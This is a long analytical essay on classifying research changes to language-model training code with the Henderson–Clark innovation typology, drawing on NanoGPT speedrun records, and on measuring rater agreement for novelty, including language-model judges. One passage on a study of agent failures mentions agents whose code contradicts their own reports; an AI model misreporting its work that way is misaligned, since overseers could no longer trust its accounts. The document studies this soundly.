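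This objection concerns how people learn, and it matters less for classifying a finished change. The three-filter design is still architectural if the filters work on the old principle and their connection to the chamber has changed, however tangled the work that led to it. Tuna and colleagues themselves keep the four types, describing them as combinations of more and less novel knowledge of each kind.

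Some finished changes are still hard to classify. Incuba's old incubators brought fluids and gases into the chamber through hoses. One new chemical unit replaced the hoses with containers that sit inside the chamber and open electronically. This counts as replacing a component if the hoses are a component, but as changing a linkage if they are the linkage between the chemical unit and the chamber, and the table has no rule for deciding which they are.

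Henderson and Clark address this sort of difficulty in the original paper by calling the distinctions "matters of degree" and saying that the table should not suggest a world neatly divided into four quadrants. On this view, an architectural innovation affects the relationships between components more than the components themselves. Even their radical example, central air conditioning, fits this reading better than a strict one, since it still uses a motor and a fan to move air.

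The same view has a longer history in the study of complex systems. *Managing technological change in the digital age* (2014) traces research on modular products to Herbert Simon's idea of nearly decomposable systems, in which interactions are strong within each part and weak between parts. If the interactions between parts are weak but never absent, almost any change to a component will slightly disturb some linkage, and the grader has to judge whether the disturbance is large enough to count. Lee and Veloso made such judgments in *Interfirm innovation under uncertainty*, where they sorted patents on automotive emission controls into architectural and component innovations, though this is simpler than using all four types.

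The grader also has to choose the level at which to classify a contribution. *Toward a Systematic Framework for Research on Dominant Designs, Technological Innovations* treats a product as a nested hierarchy of system, subsystems and components. A fan's motor, for example, is a component of the fan and also a system with its own components. If an engineer rearranges the parts inside the motor without changing its mounting or output, the change is architectural for the motor and probably incremental for the fan.

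For software, researchers can measure some of this directly. *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs* uses design structure matrices, grids that record which elements of a program depend on which others, to compare the Linux operating system with the Mozilla web browser. Baldwin, MacCormack and Rusnak, in *Hidden Structure*, applied a related network method to a large sample of software releases. A grader with maps of a program before and after a change could count the dependencies that appeared or disappeared instead of relying on an impression.

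A map of this kind would still miss some architectural changes. Canon's aligner had the same components as Kasper's, and in both machines the gap-setting mechanism was connected to the other components. The machines differed in how precise those connections had to be. A grader who compared only the two lists of dependencies could easily have made Kasper's mistake and called the Canon machine a copy.

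## Applying the typology to a research change

Henderson and Clark wrote about products that a single organization designs, makes and sells to an end user, so the product was the system. A program that trains a language model has no such obvious boundary. It depends on a compiler and a set of processors, and it contains a neural network made of layers, each with its own parts. Anyone who grades a change to the program first has to decide which of these is the system and what its components are.

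There is no established procedure for grading code this way. The rule below is an illustration based on Henderson and Clark's definitions, and nobody has tested whether graders using it would agree.

### A rule in five steps

1. Fix the boundary. State which system the grade applies to and which version of it is the baseline.
2. List the components. For each one, write down its function, its core concept (the principle by which it does the job), and what it exchanges with the others.
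3. Ask whether any component now does its job on a different principle. A new number in an old formula doesn't count.
4. Ask whether any linkage has changed. A linkage changes if components exchange something they didn't exchange before, or if one component starts to depend on a property of another that used not to matter. Retuning an existing setting doesn't count.
5. Assign the type. If both answers are no, the change is incremental. A new concept alone makes it modular, a new linkage alone makes it architectural, and both together make it radical.

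The second half of step 4 is there to catch cases like Canon's aligner.

The two-by-two table has no cell for a change that adds a component and removes nothing. Under the rule, an addition counts as a changed linkage because it connects something new to the old parts. A core concept counts as replaced only if an older component no longer performs its function. Another grader could reasonably choose a different convention.

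For a small language model similar to GPT-2, the list in step 2 might look like this. A token is a word or part of a word, and a gradient shows how the model's error would respond to a small change in each weight.

| Component | Function | Core concept |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Turns each token into a list of numbers | A learned table with one row per token |
| Attention layer | Moves information between positions in the text | Each position draws on others according to how well they match |
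| Feedforward layer | Processes each position separately | Two matrix multiplications with a simple nonlinear function between them |
| Output head | Predicts the next token | A score for every token in the vocabulary |
| Optimizer | Turns gradients into changes to the weights | Scale each weight's change by its own past gradients |
| Learning-rate schedule | Sets the size of the changes at each step | A function of the step number that shrinks toward the end |

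### A new learning-rate schedule

A common schedule lowers the learning rate along half a cosine wave. At step t of T, the rate is ½(1 + cos(πt/T)) times its maximum. Suppose a researcher instead holds the rate at its maximum for the first 60% of training and then lowers it linearly to zero. This change is incremental because the schedule is still a function of the step number and still passes one number to the optimizer.

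By contrast, a schedule that cut the learning rate whenever the validation loss (the model's prediction error on held-back text) stopped falling would be at least an architectural change, because it would add a new linkage from the evaluation code to the schedule. "A new learning-rate schedule" can therefore describe two types of innovation.

Some linkages show up only when somebody runs the code. One student found several in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed validation loss as fast as possible on eight graphics processors. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes the idea of starting training on short stretches of text and lengthening them in stages. The estimated saving was about 3 seconds in a run of about 80. But each change of length triggered a recompile, and with three stages the recompiling took more time than the shorter texts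 saved. A grader who read only the code for the stages would probably have called the change incremental, but it's architectural if the boundary includes the compiler.

### Muon in place of AdamW

AdamW, the standard optimizer for language models, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient and one of the gradient's square. It divides the first by the square root of the second, so a weight with large, erratic gradients changes by smaller amounts. It also shrinks all the weights slightly at each step. AdamW computes each weight's update without using the other weights.

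Muon treats a layer's weights as a matrix. It keeps a running average of the gradient, also a matrix, and evens it out before using it. Any matrix M can be written as USVᵀ, where U and V hold directions and the diagonal matrix S holds the strength of M along each of them. Muon replaces M with roughly UVᵀ, which gives every direction about the same strength. Computing U, S and V exactly would take too long, so Muon scales M down to a matrix X and repeats one update five times:

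X ← aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X

With a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315, the update keeps the directions unchanged and moves the strengths to between about 0.7 and 1.1. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024), the speedrun's public log, lists Muon as the third record, which cut the training time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes.

The core concept changed, from scaling each weight separately to equalizing a whole matrix. The linkages mostly stayed the same, since the optimizer still takes in gradients and puts out weight changes. In *Muon*, Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) say that users who replace a tuned AdamW with Muon should need to tune only Muon's learning rate. The documentation for PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, describes an adjustment that lets Muon reuse AdamW's learning rate, which removes even that task. Muon is therefore a modular innovation, although it replaces only part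 of AdamW's role. *MeqMuon* (2026) explains that AdamW still updates the embeddings, the output head and any weights that don't form a matrix.

Henderson and Clark give a reason to be careful with swaps like this. Established aircraft makers knew they needed to learn about jet engines, but they missed how differently the new engine would interact with the rest of the plane. Something similar, on a smaller scale, happened with Muon. It needs the whole matrix to compute an update, whereas AdamW can update a weight without the rest of its matrix, so engineers using AdamW can split a large matrix across processors however they like. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) lists adaptations made as people applied Muon to larger models, including rescaled updates, a variant for stability and another that reduces communication between processors. *Towards Understanding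 the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (2026) adds that Muon is sensitive to the learning-rate schedule. The modular grade seems safe in the speedrun but is more debatable for a very large model spread over many processors.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has graded the speedrun's records on its own scales. It rates the depth of the idea behind Muon "Breakthrough" and its provenance "Invented", the top level on each scale. These grades are compatible with classifying Muon as modular because they use different criteria. METR reserves "Breakthrough" for new research that others adopt widely, and cites Muon's later use in the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. The rule for classifying a change as modular doesn't consider novelty or adoption, so Muon would still be modular if Jordan had copied it from a textbook or if nobody had used it again.

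The modular grade could be assigned on the day of the record in October 2024, while "Breakthrough" depended on what other developers did later. Applying the word "invented" also takes some judgment, because Jordan traces the method of evening out the matrix to a draft paper by Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse. Still, METR's grade is more useful than the modular one for someone who wants to know whether an AI agent has produced anything as good as Muon.

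### Skip connections and paired heads

In an ordinary transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, information passes through a stack of layers in order. U-Net, an image-processing network from 2015, also sends the output of each early layer directly to a matching late one. In the speedrun's eleventh record, Brendan Hogan applied this pattern to the transformer. In a stack of twelve layers, the first feeds the twelfth, the second feeds the eleventh, and so on. This is an architectural innovation because each layer does the same job by the same principle as before, but the later layers now also receive output directly from the early ones.

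Paired-head attention is harder to place. An attention layer computes three vectors for each position, called a query, a key and a value. It compares each query with the keys at other positions and uses the results to take a weighted average of the values:

output = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

Q, K and V collect the queries, keys and values, d is the length of each query, and softmax turns a row of scores into weights that add up to 1. The layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads. Duvvuri, Ekbote and colleagues (2026) stress in *Interleaved Head Attention* that the heads normally work in isolation, so a layer with H heads produces exactly H patterns of attention.

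Paired-head attention interleaves the queries, keys and values of two heads into one sequence of double length and runs ordinary attention on it, so a query from one head can match a key from the other. Duvvuri and colleagues' related design mixes all the heads in learned proportions before interleaving them, and it also leaves the attention formula unchanged.

Paired-head attention is incremental if the attention layer counts as one component, as in the list above. The layer still moves information between positions by matching them, and it exchanges the same things with neighboring components. The change is architectural if the components are the heads, because existing heads now interact in a new way. METR counts the mechanism as invented, with no clear precedent, which is compatible with either grade.

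The incremental grade also misses a small side effect. djdumpling later wanted to correct each head's output using that head's value vectors. The correction didn't fit the paired layers, where the values were arranged across two heads, so the final version covered only the unpaired layers. The pairing had constrained later work in a way that nobody would have found by checking the layer's inputs and outputs.

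### FlashAttention and the transformer

FlashAttention changes how a graphics processor computes the attention formula without changing the formula. The straightforward method computes the full table of scores QKᵀ, writes it to the processor's main memory, reads it back to apply softmax, and reads it again to multiply by V. For 65,536 tokens, the table has more than four billion entries per head, and moving them takes longer than the arithmetic.

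FlashAttention divides the table into blocks that fit in a small, fast memory on the chip. Softmax makes this difficult because each weight depends on the sum of a whole row, and the processor holds only part of the row at a time. So the program keeps a running maximum and a running sum for each row, and rescales its partial answer whenever a new block arrives. It never stores the full table, and the result is the same apart from rounding.

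Someone who lists a network's layers would call this an incremental improvement, since it is a faster version of the same component. For someone who writes code for graphics processors, the components are the two multiplications and the softmax. These work on the same principles as before, but they now exchange small blocks on the chip instead of whole tables through main memory, which makes the change an architectural innovation. The change also affects people who design networks. When djdumpling tried a form of attention that needed the full table, that form was too slow at the speedrun's text length.

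The transformer itself replaced recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time. A recurrent network keeps a summary h of everything so far and updates it with each new token x:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

A recurrent network processes text one word at a time, so information from the first word reaches the hundredth only if it persists through 99 updates. In 2017, Google researchers proposed the transformer, which removes this chain of updates. Each position can draw directly on any earlier one, and training can process all positions at once. Because the transformer doesn't process words in sequence, it needs separate information about their order. The change is radical because both the principle for moving information through the text and the connections within the network are new.

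Translation systems already used attention alongside recurrence before 2017. The 2017 change is radical because attention replaced recurrence.

### The level of the system

The six grades depend heavily on what the grader lists as components. The table shows three applications of the rule. The optimizer and the schedule are outside the network, so they are not split into smaller components in any of the three.

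| Change | Whole network is one component | Layers are components | Parts inside a layer are components |
|---|---|---|---|
| New learning-rate schedule | Incremental | Incremental | Incremental |
| Muon for AdamW | Modular | Modular | Modular |
| U-Net skip connections | Incremental | Architectural | Architectural |
| Paired-head attention | Incremental | Incremental | Architectural |
| FlashAttention | Incremental | Incremental | Architectural |
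| Transformer for recurrence | Modular | Radical | Radical |

In the first column, four of the six changes are incremental and none is architectural or radical. In the last column, only one is incremental. Even the transformer becomes a modular innovation if the system is, say, a translation program in which one network replaces another and the inputs and outputs are still tokens and predictions. The share of innovations classed as architectural could therefore depend mostly on which components are listed.

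The best fix is to write the list before looking at any changes and use it for all of them, whether people or agents made them. This makes the grades comparable, but a change can still combine several types. In a related task, *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) compared the software around 13 coding agents on the same 12 dimensions, using a fixed version of each program and tying every claim to a file and line number. The agents still didn't fall into neat types, and 11 of the 13 combined several basic control loops.

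A list written for transformers also works poorly for radical changes, because it has no row for whatever might replace the transformer. People most want to detect this sort of change, but to grade one, the grader would have to revise the list and regrade the earlier changes.

With a fixed list of types, a grader can also see when a task has ruled some of them out in advance. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents could change only the optimizer, schedules, initialization and some other settings. No agent could have submitted a skip connection between layers, so the absence of one is not evidence that the agents couldn't think of it.

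### Two meanings of "architecture"

Jordan lists three of the speedrun's improvements under "modernized architecture", using "architecture" in its machine-learning sense. If the parts of a layer are treated as the components, each of the three is a different type of innovation.

ReLU² is a new formula for the nonlinear function in the feedforward layer. It does the same job in the same place, so it's incremental. QK-norm applies normalization, which the network already used elsewhere, to the queries and keys before their dot product. This connects an old component in a new way, so the change is architectural. Rotary embeddings change how the network represents word order. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token before the first layer, whereas rotary embeddings rotate the queries and keys inside every attention layer by an angle that depends on position. Both the principle and the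 connections are new, so rotary embeddings are radical under the rule.

Few researchers would use the word "radical" for a few lines of code that most of them now include by habit. The grade follows from the definitions, but the change is radical only within a small subsystem. Any count of radical innovations needs to include the size of each affected system, because it would be silly to count this change alongside the transformer without that distinction.

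An architectural innovation can also leave the network unchanged. The speedrun's sixth record kept the same model but spread Muon's extra calculations across the eight processors, which cut the time from 15.2 minutes to 13.1. If each processor is a component, the new exchange of work between them is a changed linkage.

Calling the machine-learning sense "network design" would avoid some confusion, and the fixed component list prevents most of the remaining confusion. But this approach takes more work, because someone who understands the code has to decide whether an edit changes a principle or a connection, while a program can check whether an edit falls in the part of the file that defines the network.

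### Bundles of changes

Hogan's U-Net record added skip connections and doubled the learning rate. The first change is architectural and the second is incremental, so the record as a whole has no single type. Readers also can't tell from the record how much of the drop from 7.8 to 7.2 minutes came from each change. Many other records combine changes too, including the fifth, which combined four, and the twentieth, which combined five.

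The obvious fix is to grade each separable change on its own, but someone first has to show that the changes are separable. djdumpling's submission is a good test because it includes the measurements needed to show this. The correction mentioned above removes the part of each head's output that points along the token's own value vector, since the network already carries that information forward by another route. A learned number for each head sets how much to remove. The submission combined this correction with 30 fewer training steps and had to finish with a loss of 3.28 or less.

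| Version | Steps | Time (seconds) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous program | 1,440 | 80.40 | 3.2794 |
| Fewer steps only | 1,410 | 78.76 | 3.2832 (fails) |
| Correction and fewer steps | 1,410 | 79.85 | 3.2787 |

Cutting the 30 steps saves 1.64 seconds but leaves the loss above the target. The correction brings the loss back under the target and adds about 1.1 seconds of computation. Neither change would have set a record alone, so it makes little sense to divide the half-second gain between them. Here the correction is the research idea, and the shorter run is how a better model becomes a faster time in this contest. It seems right to grade the correction and treat the 30-step cut as part of the measurement.

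Most bundles don't come with a table like this, and producing one can take many runs. djdumpling ran each version ten times because identical programs finish with slightly different losses. At that rate, testing all 16 combinations of the four changes in the fifth record would take 160 runs. The results also depend on how the grader splits the bundle. If a grader divides a tidy-up into twelve small edits but leaves a new mechanism whole, the agent's share of incremental changes rises although the work is the same. Some combinations shouldn't be split. A new component that works only after its neighbors have changed is probably one innovation, and grading the pieces separately would hide the linkage between them.

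### Type and importance

The speedrun gives little support for ranking the four types from incremental at the bottom to radical at the top. Muon, a modular change, cut the training time by 21%. The U-Net connections, an architectural change, cut it by 8% with help from the doubled learning rate. Upgrading PyTorch, which was hardly an innovation by the contestant, also cut it by 8%.

These are only three cases, but research on other industries supports the same conclusion. In *A Structural Approach to Assessing Innovation*, Gatignon and colleagues (2002) developed separate scales for an innovation's type, its place in the product and its effect on a firm's skills. The correlations between the scales were generally small, so an innovation's score on one is usually a poor predictor of its score on another.

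Impact therefore needs its own score, though gains over different baselines are hard to compare. djdumpling's correction saved 0.7% of the training time, but contestants had already been improving the program for almost two years. Muon came after only one earlier improvement. Nobody knows how much time the correction would have saved in 2024, or how much Muon would save if someone discovered it today.

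A contest that stops as soon as a small model reaches a modest target may also overstate the value of an optimizer that is fast only early in training. According to *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer*, this is typically true of Muon, and switching to AdamW later can give a better final model. Muon's adoption in much larger models suggests that its advantage was real, but that evidence came months later.

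## Whether raters agree

The five-step rule for grading a research change relies on judgment, so two graders who both know the code well can disagree. Researchers measure how often this happens by having several raters label the same items separately and comparing the labels. The closest tests so far involve related tasks, such as scoring research proposals for novelty, and the results are mostly discouraging.

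### Measuring agreement

Percent agreement is the share of items that two raters label the same way. It's easy to understand, but it also counts matches that happen by luck, which are more frequent when one label is very common. If two raters each call 90% of changes incremental and assign their labels at random, they will both say "incremental" 81% of the time.

Cohen's kappa removes the agreement that luck would produce:

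κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. To get pₑ, one multiplies the two raters' shares for each label and adds up the products. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 when raters agree as often as chance predicts, and negative when they agree less often.

Plain kappa counts every disagreement as equally bad. Weighted kappa gives each pair of labels i and j a penalty w, which is 0 if the labels match and grows with the seriousness of the disagreement:

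κ_w = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼoᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼeᵢⱼ)

The term oᵢⱼ is the share of items that the first rater labels i and the second labels j, and eᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance. Researchers usually set the penalty by distance along a scale, but the four innovation types don't form one. A more natural penalty is the number of underlying questions (whether the core concept is new and whether the linkages are new) that the two raters answer differently. The penalty is then 1 if one rater chooses incremental and the other modular. It is 2 for modular and architectural, and for incremental and radical, because the raters disagree about both questions.

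Krippendorff's alpha compares disagreements directly:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between two ratings of the same item, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between any two ratings in the whole pool. For types, disagreement is 0 if two ratings match and 1 if they differ. For numerical scores, it's usually the squared difference. Alpha works with any number of raters, even when some ratings are missing. Krippendorff advised researchers to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and to draw only tentative conclusions from data between 0.667 and 0.8. These cutoffs are conventions, but they roughly show what careful coders aim for.

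### When novel changes are rare

Suppose two raters go through 250 changes and mark each one as novel or not.

| | Second rater: novel | Second rater: not novel |
|---|---|---|
| **First rater: novel** | 2 | 3 |
| **First rater: not novel** | 3 | 242 |

The two raters agree on 244 of the 250 changes, or 97.6%. But each rater calls only 2% of the changes novel, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.02² + 0.98² = 0.9608. Kappa is therefore (0.976 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or about 0.39, and alpha is also about 0.39.

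Nearly all of the 97.6% agreement comes from changes that neither rater called novel. Each rater called five changes novel, and only two were the same, so when one rater calls a change novel, the other agrees only 40% of the time. The 40% is the useful figure for anyone who wants to know how many novel changes an agent produced.

Kappa is also very imprecise here. If the raters had shared three of their five picks instead of two, percent agreement would have risen only to 98.4%, but kappa would have risen to 0.59. The usual large-sample formula gives a 95% interval of about 0 to 0.78 for the observed kappa, so 250 changes are too few to tell whether the raters are nearly useless or fairly good.

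Some statisticians think kappa is too low when one label dominates. Gwet's AC1, a common alternative, uses the same formula but estimates chance agreement for two labels as 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of either label. Here π is 0.02, so chance agreement is only about 4% and AC1 is 0.975. Agreement on the same 250 pairs of labels is therefore almost perfect by AC1 but poor by kappa. AC1 is a reasonable measure of how often raters match overall, but it gives almost no information about the rare label.

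### A judge that makes few mistakes

Rarity causes a second problem even if the truth is known. Suppose that 1% of changes are novel and that a judge, human or machine, recognizes 90% of those (its sensitivity) and correctly rejects 97% of the rest (its specificity). Out of 10,000 changes, 100 are novel, and the judge finds 90 of them. It also wrongly marks 3% of the other 9,900, or 297, as novel. The judge is therefore right about 90 of the 387 changes it calls novel, or 23%.

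To be right 90% of the time, a judge with the same sensitivity would need a specificity of about 99.9%.

The errors also distort comparisons between agents. The judge labels 3.9% of one agent's changes as novel when only 1% are. For a second agent with a true rate of 2%, it would label 4.7% as novel. The second agent's true rate is twice the first's, but its measured rate would be only about a fifth higher.

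There is a standard correction:

true share = (reported share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the numbers above, this gives 0.0087 / 0.87, or 1%. The correction works only if the specificity is known very accurately. If it's really 98% and the researcher assumes 97%, the corrected share of novel changes is slightly below zero. Measuring a specificity of 97% to within half a percentage point takes about 4,500 changes known not to be novel. For a category this rare, it's probably better for people to check every change the judge flags and a sample of those it rejects.

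### Experts' novelty scores

Two measures from management research show why reliability needs its own test. The weak correlations between Gatignon and colleagues' scales suggest that the scales measure different things, but two people could still give the same innovation different scores on any one of them. In a 2005 paper on when an invention is really radical, Kristina Dahlin and Dean Behrens compared the earlier patents that tennis-racket patents cite. Two people who run that calculation on the same patents will get the same answer, but that doesn't make the measure valid. It would also be hard to apply to an agent's edits, which rarely come with a list of citations.

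The most direct evidence about expert judgment comes from AI-Researcher, a dataset of research ideas in which several experts independently scored each idea's novelty from 1 to 10. In *Navigating Ideation Space*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured the experts' agreement on 98 of these ideas. Two experts gave the same score 19.6% of the time and were within one point 49.1% of the time. Their scores differed by 1.8 points on average. Alpha was 0.236 when the scores were treated as ranks and 0.258 when they were treated as numbers.

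An alpha of 0.258 means that the average squared difference between two scores for the same idea was 74% of that between two scores picked at random from the whole dataset. Knowing that two experts read the same proposal therefore helps little in predicting how close their scores will be.

Averaging several experts' scores improves reliability because individual quirks partly cancel out. If one expert's score has a reliability of 0.258, the standard formula gives the average of k experts' scores a reliability of 0.258k / (1 + 0.258(k − 1)). Three experts give about 0.51, and it takes twelve to reach 0.8. Few evaluations of AI agents could use twelve experts per change.

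Liu and colleagues use the low agreement to defend their automated novelty score, which has a correlation of 0.37 with the experts' average. They argue that this is close to the practical limit, since no method can be expected to match an expert better than another expert does. This seems wrong, because a method that perfectly captured what the experts have in common would have none of their individual noise. Its correlation with a single expert would be about √0.258, or 0.51, and its correlation with an average would be higher.

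Peer review shows a similar level of agreement. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared independent reviewers' preferences between pairs of papers, using 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. The reviewers preferred the same paper 61.0% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The team also trained a model on working scientists' ratings of hypotheses. In biology, it picked the hypothesis that a scientist had rated more novel 69% of the time. The comparison is loose because the two results involve different people and different judgments, but it supports the idea that a model can do better than an additional reviewer.

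None of these experts was grading code. Raters scoring novelty have to remember a whole literature and place an idea on a ten-point scale. It may well be easier to judge whether a particular component changed its principle, as the innovation typology requires. But the typology doesn't measure novelty, so an evaluator who wants to know whether an agent invented anything still has to rate novelty.

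### Three models as annotators

Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, used language models as raters. They gave research agents sets of five published papers and had the agents propose new ideas. Three models (from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families) then read each idea alongside its five papers. Each model separately decided whether the idea contained a research question absent from the papers, and whether it contained a method absent from them.

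All three models gave the same answer for 74.0% of the ideas on questions and 77.6% on methods. AC1 was 0.771 for questions and 0.809 for methods, and Tang and Yang conclude that the annotation is reliable.

The reported figures are enough to estimate kappa. On questions, the three models were unanimous in 74.0% of cases. In the other 26.0%, exactly one of the three pairs matched, because there were only two possible answers. Average agreement between two models was therefore 0.740 + 0.260/3, or 82.7%. An AC1 of 0.771 then implies that the models found a new question in about 14% of cases. At that rate, chance alone produces about 76% agreement, so kappa is only about 0.28. The same calculation gives about 0.32 for methods.

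The models had much the same difficulty agreeing as the two raters did with 250 changes. When one model labeled an idea as having a new research question, another did so only about 38% of the time. The finding that agents rarely propose new questions may still hold, since all three models usually did not apply that label. A list of the ideas with new questions would be much less reliable.

Tang and Yang included no human labels in this check. "New" also meant only that something didn't appear in five papers, a much lower bar than being new to a field.

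### A distance score and three triplets

*InnoGym* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measures a new solution's novelty as its distance from the nearest known solution. An AI agent summarizes each solution to a task and writes it out as pseudocode. A language model then compares two solutions on six aspects of their method, scoring each aspect from 0 (essentially the same) to 4 (a completely different approach). The distance is the average of the six scores, converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

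This score was checked against human judgment on three sets of three methods. Each set has a reference method, a second method from the same family, and a third that solves the problem in a different way. One set consists of NeRF, which uses a neural network to represent a three-dimensional scene, and two later methods, NSVF and Instant-NGP. The other two sets cover how models learn from unlabeled images and how they handle long texts. One PhD student in each field rated the distances, and in all three sets the model's scores matched the student's ratings on which method was farther from the reference.

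That is three successes in three attempts, which random guessing would produce one time in eight. Zhang and colleagues also report correlations of 0.99 or higher between the model and the students, but three data points are too few to support much of a conclusion. They chose methods whose order they already considered clear, and the model's training data may have covered several of them, so an agent's overnight edits would be harder to judge.

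A second check used 50 sets of short programs. Each set had an original, a variant with only superficial changes, such as renamed variables, and a variant with a different algorithm or implementation. The average distance from the original was 1.0 for the superficial variants and 9.75 for the others, so the score largely ignores cosmetic edits. Three graduate students also rated eight of the sets, and the model matched their averaged judgment in six. In two of those six, both the students and the model gave every program a distance of zero.

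The averaging also gives too little weight to a large change in a single component. Suppose an agent replaces an optimizer with one based on a completely different principle and changes nothing else. If this affects only one of the six aspects, the solution gets one 4 and five 0s, for a distance of about 17. Another agent that slightly changes all six aspects gets six 1s, for a distance of 25, so its solution would rank higher.

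### Novelty in four steps

One way to make a novelty scale less vague is to break it into yes-or-no questions. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RINI*, did this to study proposals that claim credit for ideas already in the literature. Their scale has four thresholds:

1. The claim goes beyond repeating known work.
2. It is more than an ordinary application or adaptation.
3. It offers a substantive advance in method, mechanism, evidence or evaluation.
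4. It is a first, or it is superior, unique or new to the whole field.

A yes at any threshold requires a yes at all the earlier ones, so each claim gets a level from 0 to 4. A language model rates each claim twice, in separate calls. It first reads the claim alone and rates how much novelty the text asserts. It then reads the claim next to an earlier paper and rates how much novelty the evidence supports. A proposal that presents an old mechanism as a breakthrough might get a 4 on the first rating and a 1 on the second.

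Separating the two judgments is useful because people seem to find the first one fairly easy. Du and colleagues gave five people 60 pairs of statements each and asked which statement in each pair made the stronger claim. The team had written each pair with an intended answer. Excluding the few pairs that people marked as unclear, they chose the intended answer 97% of the time.

Judging claims against the evidence was harder. In the study's main evaluation, five annotators assessed revised proposals without knowing which method had produced a revision or which model had written the original. Only one annotator assessed each revision, but the same 360 originals appeared next to revisions by different methods, and each time an annotator judged whether the original needed correction. For two of the methods, these judgments matched for 272 of the 360 originals (76%). However, 255 of the matches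 were on the most common answer, that the original needed correction, so chance accounts for much of the agreement. The accompanying revision may also have influenced the answer.

Du and colleagues discuss a weakness in the top threshold, which is that the first use of a known method on a dataset can count as a "first" even if the work is routine. Two raters could therefore agree on a 4 for very different reasons, so a grader would need to record what the work is claimed to be the first to do.

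### Categories refined until people agreed

The highest agreement comes from a study of agents' failures. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 800 runs of agents attempting scientific research tasks and sorted what went wrong into 45 patterns. Three experts independently labeled a sample of 50 runs. They then added, merged and clarified categories and labeled again, and kappa reached 0.85 in the fifth round.

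Fei and colleagues also built an AI judge that could read an agent's code and logs and rerun some of its calculations. Its kappa with the human labels was 0.75 for individual patterns and 0.83 for four broad causes. A simpler judge, which saw only the transcript and answered in one step, reached 0.53 and 0.62. This is encouraging for code, because it suggests that agreement improves when the judge can inspect the work itself. They also found it easier to settle failures that leave a concrete trace, such as code that contradicts the report, than failures that require judging the agent's reasoning.

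However, the same experts reached 0.85 after four rounds of working out their differences. By then they knew how the others understood the categories, and they may have remembered particular runs. The figure shows that people who work together can learn to agree on these categories, but not how well a fourth expert would agree with them using only the written definitions, or how well the original three would agree on 50 new runs.

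Revising the categories is sensible, and the typology would probably need several rounds of it. But measuring reliability on the items used for the revision is like reporting a model's accuracy on its training data. Using new items that nobody has discussed avoids this problem.

### Shared mistakes

Agreement is evidence of accuracy only if the raters make separate mistakes. Suppose the judge with 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity is joined by a second who is equally good and makes errors independently, and a change counts as novel only if both say so. They will both recognize 81 of the 100 novel changes and both wrongly mark about 9 of the other 9,900. About 90% of the changes they both call novel will then be novel, up from 23% with one judge.

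If the second judge instead makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, the two will agree on every change and kappa will be 1, but they will still be right only 23% of the time.

Language models are probably somewhere in between, because they learn from much of the same text and developers train them in similar ways. Liu and colleagues give a small example in which six models scored two proposals that experts scored 5.50 and 5.67 on average. All six models scored both proposals higher, and three gave both an 8. One proposal took a classical method for combining opinions and applied it to question answering, which the experts recognized as an old technique in a new setting. Two examples prove little, and the expert averages are noisy, but anyone who looked only at the three models that gave 8s would have had no reason to suspect that the experts disagreed.

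In a much larger study, Bao and colleagues asked scientists who had recently posted preprints to rate hypotheses that language models had generated about the scientists' own research topics, and collected 25,139 usable sets of ratings. They then gave three models the same instructions and scale. No model's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any dimension. The models rated nearly every hypothesis in the upper middle of the scale, whereas the scientists rated weak ones harshly.

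Models also seem to score machine-written ideas higher. DeepSeek-R1 gave AI-generated hypotheses an average novelty score of 7.30 and the authors' own hypotheses 6.20. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the averages were 6.67 and 4.36. The survey contains no expert evidence that supports this difference. Such a judge would be especially bad at comparing agents with people, since it might rate the agents' work as more novel even if there were no difference. Bao and colleagues warn that when models judge models, agreement "may reflect shared priors instead of shared standards".

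Discussion can make people's errors less independent too. If three experts disagree and then talk, the most senior or most confident may persuade the others, and all three final labels will then reflect one person's opinion. Experts who work separately aren't always independent either, as the lithography forecasters' shared assumptions showed. Still, independent experts with different backgrounds have more chances to catch each other's mistakes than three similar models do.

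### Designing a proper test

A proper test of the typology would begin with changes that agents and people had made to the same kind of program, such as code for training a small language model. Before anyone graded the changes, the organizers would set the baseline and the list of components, split bundled changes where possible, and state the audience and date for judging novelty.

A random sample might contain too few unusual changes, with perhaps 230 incremental changes and three radical ones. Someone who won't serve as a rater should sort a large pool roughly into the four types and draw about 60 changes from each, half made by agents and half by people where the pool allows. The raters wouldn't know about this sorting. The organizers would need to record how many changes each sampled one represents. If 60 changes come from a group of 1,500, each represents 25, so a single radical change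 that the rough sorting missed would add 25 to the estimated number of radical changes.

Drawing equal numbers also raises kappa. Two raters with independent errors, each with 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity, would get a kappa of about 0.76 on a sample where half the changes are novel, but about 0.20 on one where 1% are. The report of the test should therefore give the full table of labels and the agreement for each type, so that readers can work out kappa for a more natural mix.

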